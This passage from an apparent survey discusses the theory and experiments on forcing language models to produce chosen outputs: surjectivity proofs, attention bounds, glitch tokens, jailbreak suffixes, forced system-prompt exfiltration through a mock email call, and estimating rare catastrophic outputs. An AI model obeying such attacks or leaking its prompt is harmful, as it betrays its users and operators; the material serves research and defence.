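The theorem's assumptions fit random strings badly. To apply the theorem to one string y, we give y a score of −1 and every other sentence a score of 1. The average score after a prompt is then 1 − 2p, where p is the probability of y after that prompt. This average is negative after every prompt only if P₋ always produces y with probability above 1/2, which no ordinary source of training text does.

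One can still try to define such a component as a source that writes y over and over. The model would then have to give n copies of y in a row a probability of at least α, however large n is. A model that copies well might come close, because each further copy is very likely after the first few, but even a constant 1 percent chance of stopping after each copy eventually pushes the probability below any fixed α. Even if the assumption held, the theorem's prompt would be a sample from P₋, which is a run of copies of y. For a random string, the theorem therefore guarantees at best that the model can repeat the string when the prompt already contains it.

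### Every output vector has an input vector

In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) study which output vectors a network can produce, rather than which behaviours. A function is surjective if every possible output has at least one input that produces it. Some weights prevent this. For example, a network whose weights are all zero has only one output. They therefore call a type of network almost always surjective if the exceptions, among both weights and outputs, have zero volume. Training would practically never end on these exceptional weights.

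| Part of a network | Almost always surjective? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Any continuous function with Pre-LayerNorm | Yes | The output stays within a fixed distance of the input |
| Linear attention, which has no softmax | Yes | With earlier inputs fixed, large inputs give large outputs in every direction |
| Softmax attention alone | No | For some weights, a position's own vector loses its influence as it grows |
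| Two-layer perceptron alone | No | If all the weights into one output number are positive, that number has a minimum |

Models in the style of GPT use the arrangement in the first row. Layer normalisation rescales a vector to a standard size before the attention layer or perceptron processes it, and a residual connection then adds the original vector back. The result is

$$g(x) = x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$$

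Because LN(x) is bounded, f(LN(x)) has length at most some number M, so g moves every vector by at most M. When x is a single number, this means that g takes every value, because g is continuous and g(x) runs from far below zero to far above it as x does.

In higher dimensions, Jiang and Haghtalab use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which any continuous map from a ball into itself leaves at least one point unmoved. For a target y, the map that sends x to y − f(LN(x)) takes a large enough ball into itself, so some x* satisfies x* = y − f(LN(x*)). Then x* + f(LN(x*)) = y, which means g(x*) = y. A composition of surjective functions is surjective, so the result extends from one layer to the whole stack.

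The proof allows x* to be any vector, and x* will almost never be a token's embedding. A finite set of prompts can produce only a finite set of output vectors, so no model is surjective from text to vectors. But an attacker using text doesn't need an exact output vector. Greedy decoding picks the same token for every vector in a region, and some prompt may produce a vector in that region. The theorem doesn't establish whether one does, and Jiang and Haghtalab acknowledge that it doesn't directly apply to prompt-based attacks on models that generate token by token.

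They also prove that when the model's first output vector becomes its next input, many pairs of first and second output vectors are impossible, whatever the weights. Each layer changes a vector by a limited amount, so the second output vector must lie within some distance C of the first.

However, this doesn't rule out any pair of tokens. A language model feeds back the embedding of the token it has chosen, not its output vector. The choice also depends mainly on the vector's direction, and two short vectors can be close together while pointing in any two directions.

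Jiang and Haghtalab used gradient descent to search for input vectors that would make GPT-2 produce each of 45 outputs. Twenty were sentences of 7 to 37 words from *New York Times* articles published in 2025, long after GPT-2's training. The other 25 were strings of 2 to 50 random words. The search succeeded on all 45 and took about ten seconds per token.

In this experiment, the attacker supplied a new vector for every output token, and the model never had to continue from its own output. That made the task easier than in the embedding attacks by Fort and by Kuratov and colleagues, where one vector controlled dozens or hundreds of tokens while the model read its own output. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the theorem than for how much a prompt can control.

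### A bound for one attention layer

The self-attention control theorem by Bhargava and colleagues rules out some outputs. It applies to a single attention layer whose input consists of k vectors that the attacker controls and some fixed vectors. The attacker wants the layer to produce a particular output vector at each fixed position i.

Let rᵢ be the length of the sideways part of the layer's output when only the fixed vectors are present, meaning the part perpendicular to the desired output. The desired output is unreachable if, at any position,

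$$r_i > k\,\frac{e^{a}}{g_i}\,\sigma_v M_u, \qquad a = \frac{\sigma_q\,\sigma_{key}\,M_u M_x}{\sqrt{d_{key}}}$$

The three σ's are the largest singular values of the layer's weight matrices, each of which is the greatest factor by which its matrix can lengthen a vector. M_u is the length of the longest controlled vector, and M_x is the length of the longest fixed vector. d_key is the number of dimensions in the vectors that the layer compares to determine how much attention each position gets.

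An attention layer multiplies each input vector by the value matrix and outputs a weighted average of the resulting "value" vectors. The value vector for a controlled input has length at most σ_v M_u. The query and key matrices determine the weights. Before the layer divides the weights by their total, each controlled vector has a weight of at most e^a, and the fixed vectors have a combined weight of gᵢ.

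To produce the desired output, the controlled vectors must cancel the sideways part that comes from the fixed ones. Before the division, that part has length gᵢrᵢ, and k controlled vectors can supply at most k e^a σ_v M_u, so they can't cancel it if k e^a σ_v M_u < gᵢrᵢ. The division shrinks both by the same factor, so it doesn't change the comparison.

In an invented example with gᵢ = 20, σ_v = 1, M_u = 1 and a = 1, each controlled vector can cancel a sideways part of length at most 0.14. If rᵢ is 0.5, three vectors can't produce the desired output, but four might. Tripling the length of the controlled vectors also raises a to 3. The limit per vector then rises to 3.0, and the theorem no longer rules out producing the output with a single vector. Large singular values weaken the bound in the same way, because two of them appear in the exponent.

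This theorem carries over to text more easily than Jiang and Haghtalab's does, because token embeddings are among the vectors it covers. But it covers only one layer. After the first layer of a real model, the vectors at the fixed positions contain information from the attacker's tokens, so they are no longer fixed. Residual connections and perceptrons also make possible some outputs that attention can't produce alone. In Jiang and Haghtalab's table, for example, softmax attention is not almost always surjective by itself, but it is with Pre-LayerNorm and a residual connection.

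The theorem also concerns an exact output direction, whereas greedy decoding can pick the same token when the output deviates slightly. One layer's inability to produce a particular output may therefore not affect which token the model writes. Bhargava and colleagues list extending the theorem to whole transformer blocks as an open problem.

### Tokens that can never come first

Some tokens might never be the most probable, even if an attacker could choose the model's final vector h freely. The output layer holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's score is the dot product of its vector with h. (Some models also add a constant for each token, which is omitted here.) Each vector has only d entries, fewer than the V tokens in the vocabulary, so the matrix of output vectors has rank at most d and the model can't set all V scores independently.

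The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them all. In two dimensions, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around them. Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) prove in *Stolen Probability* that a token whose vector lies inside the convex hull of the token vectors always scores lower than at least one token on the hull's boundary.

Suppose three tokens lie at the corners of a triangle, A at (0, 2), B at (−2, −1) and C at (2, −1), and a fourth token, D, lies inside it at (0, 0.5).

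| Final vector h | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Score of D | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0.5 | A |
| (1, 0) | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 | C |
| (−1, 0) | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | B |
| (0, −1) | −2 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | B and C |
| (0, 0.23) | 0.46 | −0.23 | −0.23 | 0.12 | A |

D's vector is half of A's plus a quarter each of B's and C's. Its score is therefore always the same weighted average of their scores, so it can't exceed the largest of them. In the last row, D has its highest possible probability, 26 percent, but A still has 37 percent, so greedy decoding would never produce D, although sampling could. If D's vector were (0, −3), outside the triangle, the final vector (0, −2) would give D a probability of 96 percent.

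Demeter and colleagues looked for such words in small language models trained on Wikipedia articles. They classified 6,155 words as interior in a recurrent network with 50-dimensional vectors, and 2,064 in one with 200-dimensional vectors. These counts are rough because computing the hull exactly took too long above ten dimensions, and the researchers tuned their approximate method to flag at least 1,000 words in each model. But the flagged words did have very low probabilities. In the 200-dimensional model, the 500 flagged words that reached the highest probabilities peaked at 0.1 percent on average, compared with 99 percent for the top 500 other words.

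According to *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023), Grivas and colleagues showed in 2022 that small recurrent models may have words they can never rank as most likely, but that modern transformers rarely do. The paper also used their code to check two models and found no such words in either.

High dimension probably explains much of this. Suppose every output vector consisted of 4,096 independent random numbers with variance one. A token's dot product with itself would be about 4,096, while its largest dot product with any of 128,000 other tokens would be only about 280. Setting h to the token's own vector would therefore rank that token first by a wide margin. Trained vectors aren't random, so a few could still lie inside the hull, particularly short ones near the centre.

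If a model has such a token, no prompt can make it produce a token sequence that contains it, however good the search. The model may still be able to produce the same text, because it can often spell the same characters with other tokens. The models that Demeter and colleagues tested had no such alternative because each token was a whole word.

### Tokens that models fail to repeat

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) found another set of difficult tokens while developing a gradient-based method that finds prompts for a chosen completion. When they clustered GPT tokens by their embeddings, the same odd strings repeatedly appeared near the cluster centres. Many of these tokens were among the closest to the average of all 50,257 embeddings. One was "SolidGoldMagikarp", which ChatGPT repeated as "distribute".

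They then asked a GPT-3 model to repeat every token in the vocabulary. It failed on a few thousand, and a second test with ChatGPT reduced the list of failures to 374. They classified about 133 of these as "truly weird". When asked to repeat them, the models gave evasive replies, wrote another word, spelled out something unrelated or insulted the user. The other 241 were mostly fragments such as "ysics", which ChatGPT completed to "physics". It could write the fragment inside a word but tended not to write it alone.

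The usual explanation for these glitch tokens is that developers build the vocabulary from one collection of text and train the model on another, where some of the tokens hardly ever appear. The model then learns little about what those tokens mean as inputs. They are also almost never the correct output, so training lowers their scores in the contexts the model sees.

A model's failure to repeat a token doesn't prove that no prompt can produce it. Repetition requires the model to recognise the token in the prompt and then write it, so a model that can't recognise a token may still be able to write it. Some of the strings also appeared in answers to other questions. For example, when asked to repeat "EStreamFrame", the GPT-3 model sometimes answered "SpaceEngineers", which is also on the list of weird tokens. The model could therefore write that text, although it may have used several ordinary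 tokens to do so. A more direct test would use a gradient-based search to look for prompts that produce each glitch token without containing it.

Rumbelow and Watkins also found that many of these tokens made GPT-3's answers vary even at temperature zero. Near-ties between the top tokens, combined with small rounding differences, could explain this. For these prompts, it is unclear what counts as a reachable output, because the same prompt may produce the target on one run but not on the next.

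Glitch tokens matter for random-token targets because a uniform draw can include them. If 133 of 50,257 tokens were impossible to output, 2.6 percent of random ten-token strings would contain at least one of them. If all 374 were impossible, 7.2 percent would. Unless glitch tokens are much more common in other vocabularies, they can't explain why the attacks in *Claudini* fell far short of forcing the average target on Llama-2. Rumbelow and Watkins's results describe particular models in early 2023, and OpenAI appeared to have changed ChatGPT's behaviour on these tokens within weeks.

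### Existence and search

Proving that no prompt can produce an output requires an argument that covers every permitted prompt, while a single working prompt is enough to prove that the output is reachable. For a single token, the output layer is sometimes enough to make that argument. Solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, can determine whether any input vector h to that layer gives the token the highest score. If no such h exists, greedy decoding will never choose the token. The token may be unreachable even if a suitable h exists, because there may be no text prompt that produces it.

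Brouwer's theorem guarantees that x* exists but gives no practical way to find it, and Jiang and Haghtalab note that their gradient descent could have failed even though a solution existed. Wolf and colleagues' proof comes closer to providing a method because it builds the prompt by sampling from the bad component. However, an attacker first has to train a substitute for that component.

A model also isn't safe just because it is hard to find an input that produces a harmful output. Jiang and Haghtalab point out that this search may be intractable in the worst case, but attackers can choose among many harmful targets and need to succeed on only some of them.

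When a search fails to find a prompt that produces a given output, such a prompt may still exist. Bhargava and colleagues found prompts of at most ten tokens that made Falcon-7b produce 46 percent of the random tokens they tried, so the share that prompts of this length can produce could be anywhere from 46 to 100 percent.

A failed search can be evidence that no working prompt exists if we know how often the same search succeeds on similar targets that have one. Suppose that, before the search, a working prompt seems as likely to exist as not. If the search finds 90 percent of existing solutions, a failure lowers the probability that one exists from 50 to 9 percent. ARCA found only 11 percent of the known solutions in the test by Carlini and colleagues, and at that rate a failure lowers the probability only to 47 percent. When the target is a string of random tokens, the search could be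 tested on strings that the model copies reliably.

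## What a forced output shows about the model

The output of a successful attack may reveal little about the model. In the exact-string experiments, the attacker wrote the whole target in advance, so they learn nothing from the output. But in a jailbreak, the model writes most of the answer.

### Dictated and elicited text

Suppose an attacker forces a model to write "Ethanol boils at 78 degrees Celsius". The sentence is true, but the attacker's loss included every token of it. The attacker could have run the same search with 58 degrees as the target, and if both searches succeed, neither output is evidence of what the model has learned about ethanol. The sentences about Harry Potter in the unlearning experiment were dictated in the same way.

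Suppose the target is only "Ethanol boils at", and the model continues with "78 degrees". The loss did not contain the number, and the attacker need not have known it, so the attack elicited the number, which probably comes from the model's training.

Elicited text can still mislead about what the model knows, because a model that guesses at random among the whole numbers from 50 to 99 is right once in 50 tries on average. Selection is a bigger problem, because an attacker may have many prompts that force the opening. If the attacker tries 50 of them and keeps the one that continues with the correct number, 78, the choice of prompt may have supplied the number. Choosing among n prompts can supply up to log₂ n bits, here 5.6 bits, enough to pick one number out of 50. In a fair test, the attacker therefore chooses the prompt before anyone sees the continuation.

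An attack by Geiping and colleagues made Llama-2-7B-Chat name Dwight Schrute, a character in the American sitcom *The Office*, as president of the United States, with a success rate of 83 percent. Without the attack, the model rejected such claims. Under attack, it went on to place the capital in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania. The attack's target text probably ended with the name, in which case the model added the county itself, presumably because the series is set in Pennsylvania. That would be evidence that the model had learned about the series, but not that it was wrong about who was president.

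Sometimes the prompt is more informative than the output. Geiping and colleagues also searched for prompts that make Llama-2 models refuse regardless of the preceding text. The refusals were stock sentences, but the prompts often contained references to bombs, guns and murder. This suggests that much of the preference data Meta used for safety training, which it had not published, concerned concrete harms of this kind. Longer prompts were harder to interpret.

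### What the model writes after the target

The loss covers only the target, so the attack does not dictate what the model generates after it. In the profanity tests by Geiping and colleagues, several replies rejected the insult immediately after it. Llama-2-13B-Chat's reply continued with a statement that this was a safe and respectful space, Llama-2-7B-Chat's with an apology and a refusal to comply, and Amber-Safe's with a question to the user, "Why are you saying that?"

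Geiping and colleagues think that in some of these cases the model treats the insult as the user's words, as in the attacks with open brackets. In others, they think the model contradicts its own earlier text, which it can't delete. Either way, the attack changed a few words but not how the model usually responds to an insult.

This recovery is less common after a jailbreak, where the forced opening agrees to help and a harmful answer is a natural continuation. But in tests by Li and colleagues, some attacks produced the exact opening without a harmful answer.

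After the repeated greeting described earlier, the model did not recover, and its replies ran on into gibberish. The longest of 50 replies without the attack had 178 tokens, and the longest with it had 7,382. The reply reached 14,613 tokens under greedy decoding, so unlucky sampling can't explain the length. It is more likely due to chat training containing almost nothing like a long run of greetings, with each strange token then becoming context for the next. The attack did not dictate the gibberish, but the gibberish shows only how badly the model predicts what should follow such a context, and reveals no hidden knowledge.

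### Skills that a prompt can bring out

Treating elicited text as evidence of what a model has learned assumes that the prompt did not supply it. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) gives a theoretical reason to expect that it did not. The paper studies prefix-tuning, which trains vectors placed before the input at every attention layer, whereas a soft prompt has such vectors only at the first layer. Every text prompt can be written as a soft prompt and every soft prompt as a prefix, so a limit on prefixes also applies to prompts placed before the input.

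Suppose that, in one attention layer, a prefix consisting of one vector s takes a share αᵢ of position i's attention. The weights on all other positions shrink by the same factor, 1 − αᵢ, and the output becomes

$$t_i' = \alpha_i W_V s + (1-\alpha_i)\,t_i$$

where tᵢ is the output without the prefix and W_V is the layer's value matrix. If the position gave one word 60 percent of its attention and another 20 percent, and the prefix takes half, the words now get 30 and 10 percent. The ratio is still three to one. The prefix can only pull the output towards the fixed vector W_V s, and the input affects only how strong the pull is. Fine-tuning the weights, by contrast, can change which words the layer attends to.

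Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on small transformers that process digit sequences. They pretrained one model to sort in ascending order and others on a mixture of four tasks: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to every digit, and adding two to every digit. The table gives accuracy in percent after they adapted each model with a prefix or by changing its weights.

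| Pretrained on | Adapted to | Prefix | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascending order | Descending order | 0 | 85 |
| Four tasks | One of the four | 90 to 98 | high |
| Four tasks | Ascending order, then adding one | 93 | – |
| Four tasks | Counting equal digits | 0 to 1 | 92 |

Before adaptation, the input didn't indicate which of the four tasks the model should perform, and the model got each one right about a quarter of the time. A single prefix vector was enough to select a task. A longer prefix could combine two learned tasks, but it could not teach the model to replace each digit with the number of times it occurs. A small weight change did teach this with the same number of trainable parameters, so the prefix didn't fail for lack of parameters.

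These models are tiny, and the rule about attention is exact only within one layer. A prefix shifts the output of one layer, which changes what the next layer attends to. Petrov and colleagues show this too, though they expect the effect to be limited. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes significantly change the attention patterns of large language models, more so when they are longer, yet still perform badly. It therefore questions whether fixed attention explains the poor performance. This doesn't refute the single-layer calculation, which the paper also uses. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) find a similar limit using a different argument. They treat a prompt as evidence that a Bayesian predictor uses to infer which pretraining task it faces, and find that some target tasks require changes to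 the weights.

The theory also may not apply to jailbreak suffixes. A suffix comes after the request, so the vectors the model computes for the suffix already depend on the request. Petrov and colleagues say their result need not hold for text prompts in that position, where GCG usually puts its attack tokens.

### Forcing one string does not require a skill

The sorting test needed one prefix that worked for every sequence. A prefix that only had to put one particular sequence in descending order would just have to produce ten fixed digits. The embedding attacks described earlier forced much longer strings, so their success doesn't contradict the limits on learning new skills.

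Controlling a model's replies to every input is harder than forcing one reply to one input. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V possible one-token replies to a given input, but V^V ways to assign a reply to every possible one-token input. One text token can select at most V of these assignments. Petrov and colleagues construct a transformer in which one freely chosen vector can select any of them. The vector contains the whole table of replies and the model only looks up the right entry, so the vector can fully control the replies even though the transformer's weights contain none of the answers.

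In *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) prove that, with suitable fixed weights, a prefix can make one attention head approximate any continuous function on a sphere. Each prefix vector marks a point on the sphere and stores a value for it, and attention blends the values of the points nearest to the input. More vectors give a closer approximation. A prefix can similarly make a transformer with enough layers approximate functions that map sequences to sequences.

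"Pretrained" is a misleading word here, because Petrov and colleagues construct the weights instead of training them. Their guarantee is also far from practical. On a sphere of dimension m ≥ 8, the number of vectors that is certain to suffice for an error of ε grows as

$$\epsilon^{-(4m^2 + 14m + 10)}$$

For m = 8, the exponent is −378, so halving the error multiplies the prefix length guaranteed to suffice by about 10¹¹⁴. This is only an upper limit on the length needed, so much shorter prefixes may work. The result is compatible with the 2023 paper because these transformers don't need to change how they weigh the input.

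*Ask, and it shall be given* proves a related result: a single transformer of finite size can compute any computable function, given the right prompt for that function. This result too is about a suitable model and does not cover every trained model.

A prompt can steer a model toward a chosen output even if the model's weights contain no learned knowledge. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, prove that soft prompts can steer a single attention layer with random weights to approximate a broad class of functions. They calculate a separate prompt for each function by solving linear equations. Because the weights are random, everything specific to a function comes from its prompt.

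This weakens any conclusion about a model's knowledge drawn from a soft prompt, but it matters less for short text prompts. Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry only about 300 bits. If such a prompt elicits an accurate answer of several hundred words on a subject it doesn't mention, most of the content must have come from the weights.

Petrov and colleagues infer from the success of jailbreaks that alignment training masks undesirable skills rather than removing them. The inference is plausible when the model supplies a correct harmful answer of its own. It doesn't follow from an exact-string attack, because the model can write a dictated sentence without having any skill related to its content.

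### Forced outputs and dispositions

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way over a range of inputs. A forced output shows only that one input produces that output. If an attack can make a model write that it prefers tea, a similar attack can probably make it write that it prefers coffee, so neither sentence is good evidence of a preference.

Behaviour under attack is better evidence about the model when the attacker hasn't specified the output. Geiping and colleagues searched for prompts that made a list of common refusal phrases unlikely, without specifying what the model should write instead. The attack achieved this objective, but the Llama-2 models often still refused, using mock-Shakespearean English.

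To measure a tendency, one has to specify a distribution of inputs and ask how often the output occurs. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study this problem for outputs too rare to find by ordinary sampling. Given an input distribution p and a target token t, they estimate the probability that the model M ranks t first. Two of their methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution q that produces the target more often and corrects for the change:

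$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[M(x)=t] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x)=t]\right]$$

Suppose a model writes the target only when two particular tokens appear at two particular positions, each with a probability of one in a thousand. The target then occurs once in a million inputs, and 65,000 random samples will probably miss it. If q gives each of the two tokens a probability of one half, a quarter of the samples produce the target. Each success gets a weight of (0.001/0.5)², or one in 250,000. Multiplying this weight by one quarter gives one in a million, the correct probability.

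Wu and Hilton use gradients to find a good sampling distribution q. Their first method raises the probability of tokens that the gradient predicts will increase the target's score, treating each position separately. The second adapts GCG into a random walk that changes one token at a time. They tested both on transformers with one, two and four layers, using eight input distributions, including random English words and fragments of Python code. The targets had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, measured by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each distribution. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times.

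Both methods gave better estimates than two alternatives that fit a distribution to the model's activations or output scores and extrapolate from it. The method that treats positions separately did better on the smaller models, and the GCG-based method did better on the larger ones, probably because tokens interact more in larger models.

A successful GCG attack shows that at least one prompt produces the output, which puts only a tiny lower limit on the output's probability. If inputs are 20 tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 32,000, any one prompt has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁰, so finding one that works guarantees only that the output is at least that likely. The output may be far more likely if many other prompts also work, but one success doesn't show that they do.

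It can also be easy to estimate an output's probability when finding an input that produces it is infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit string that behaves like a random number. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the probability that a random input produces it is clearly about 2⁻²⁵⁶.

Importance sampling can give a misleading answer when search is merely difficult. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out that for the rarest targets it often finds no input that works and returns an estimate of zero. Their method searches the space of activations, reaching the rare event through a series of less rare ones. It often beat the strongest earlier activation-based method when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally,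 but not when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. It also depends on a fitted distribution of activations, which may not match the activations that real inputs produce.

All these experiments use small models and single-token outputs under greedy decoding, and Wu and Hilton's draw each input token independently. None of the experiments show how likely a chatbot is to write a particular sentence in real conversations.

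Wu and Hilton hope that better estimation methods could help detect a model that behaves well only in training. Researchers would choose an input distribution broad enough to include any situation the model might encounter in use, then estimate how often the model does something catastrophic. That distribution would also include gibberish that makes a harmless model write alarming text. They note that the definition of a catastrophe would therefore have to exclude anything the model could do by accident, so a forced sentence would not count.

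### Whether to treat every output as insecure

Geiping and colleagues conclude that free-text input allows almost any outcome, and that any output generated from user input "has to be assumed to be insecure". The second conclusion is a rule for people who build on language models, and it needs less evidence than the first, which is about what attackers can do. A developer who can't tell which outputs an attacker could force has reason to distrust them all, even if the attacker could force only a few.

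Attacks with full access to small open models have forced many short, ordinary strings, but their results on random tokens are mixed and they barely transfer to other models. It is therefore too strong to say that attacks can force almost any exact string. Geiping and colleagues also could not push a model's internal values high enough to cause a numerical overflow, and their optimisers worked poorly when the prompt could contain only emoji or invisible characters.

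The evidence is stronger for harmful content, since attacks on open models from 2023 often got past safety training, although some models resisted transferred suffixes well. The harm depends on whether the attacker or the model supplied the content. An attacker learns nothing new from a recipe they dictated, but they might from one the model supplied. Dictated text can still harm others, such as a user who follows a forced link because they trust the chatbot.

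Text dictated by an attacker is most dangerous when a program acts on the model's output. A command to send an email works no matter who wrote it, so the attacker doesn't need the model to know anything. Current attacks can't force most random strings, but this offers little protection because commands are usually short and follow a familiar format. The model can copy any unpredictable part, such as the attacker's address, from the prompt.

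But there is little direct evidence about agents. In the refund attack described earlier, the chatbot only wrote a promise, and no money changed hands. Geiping and colleagues also tried to make Llama-2-7B-Chat repeat its system prompt and write a call to a hypothetical email service that would send the prompt to the attacker. This worked 54.7 percent of the time, compared with 90.4 percent for repetition alone. In another test, attacks of 16 tokens made the model end its reply immediately, whatever text came before them. Geiping and colleagues suggest that such an attack could interrupt an agent's work, or stop an agent that its operators no longer control.

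None of these tests involved a working agent with real tools, and Geiping and colleagues left defences such as input filters for others to study. Their rule still makes sense for agents, because following it means putting safeguards outside the model. If a payment system requires a person to approve every refund, an attacker can't get the money just by forcing the chatbot to promise a refund.
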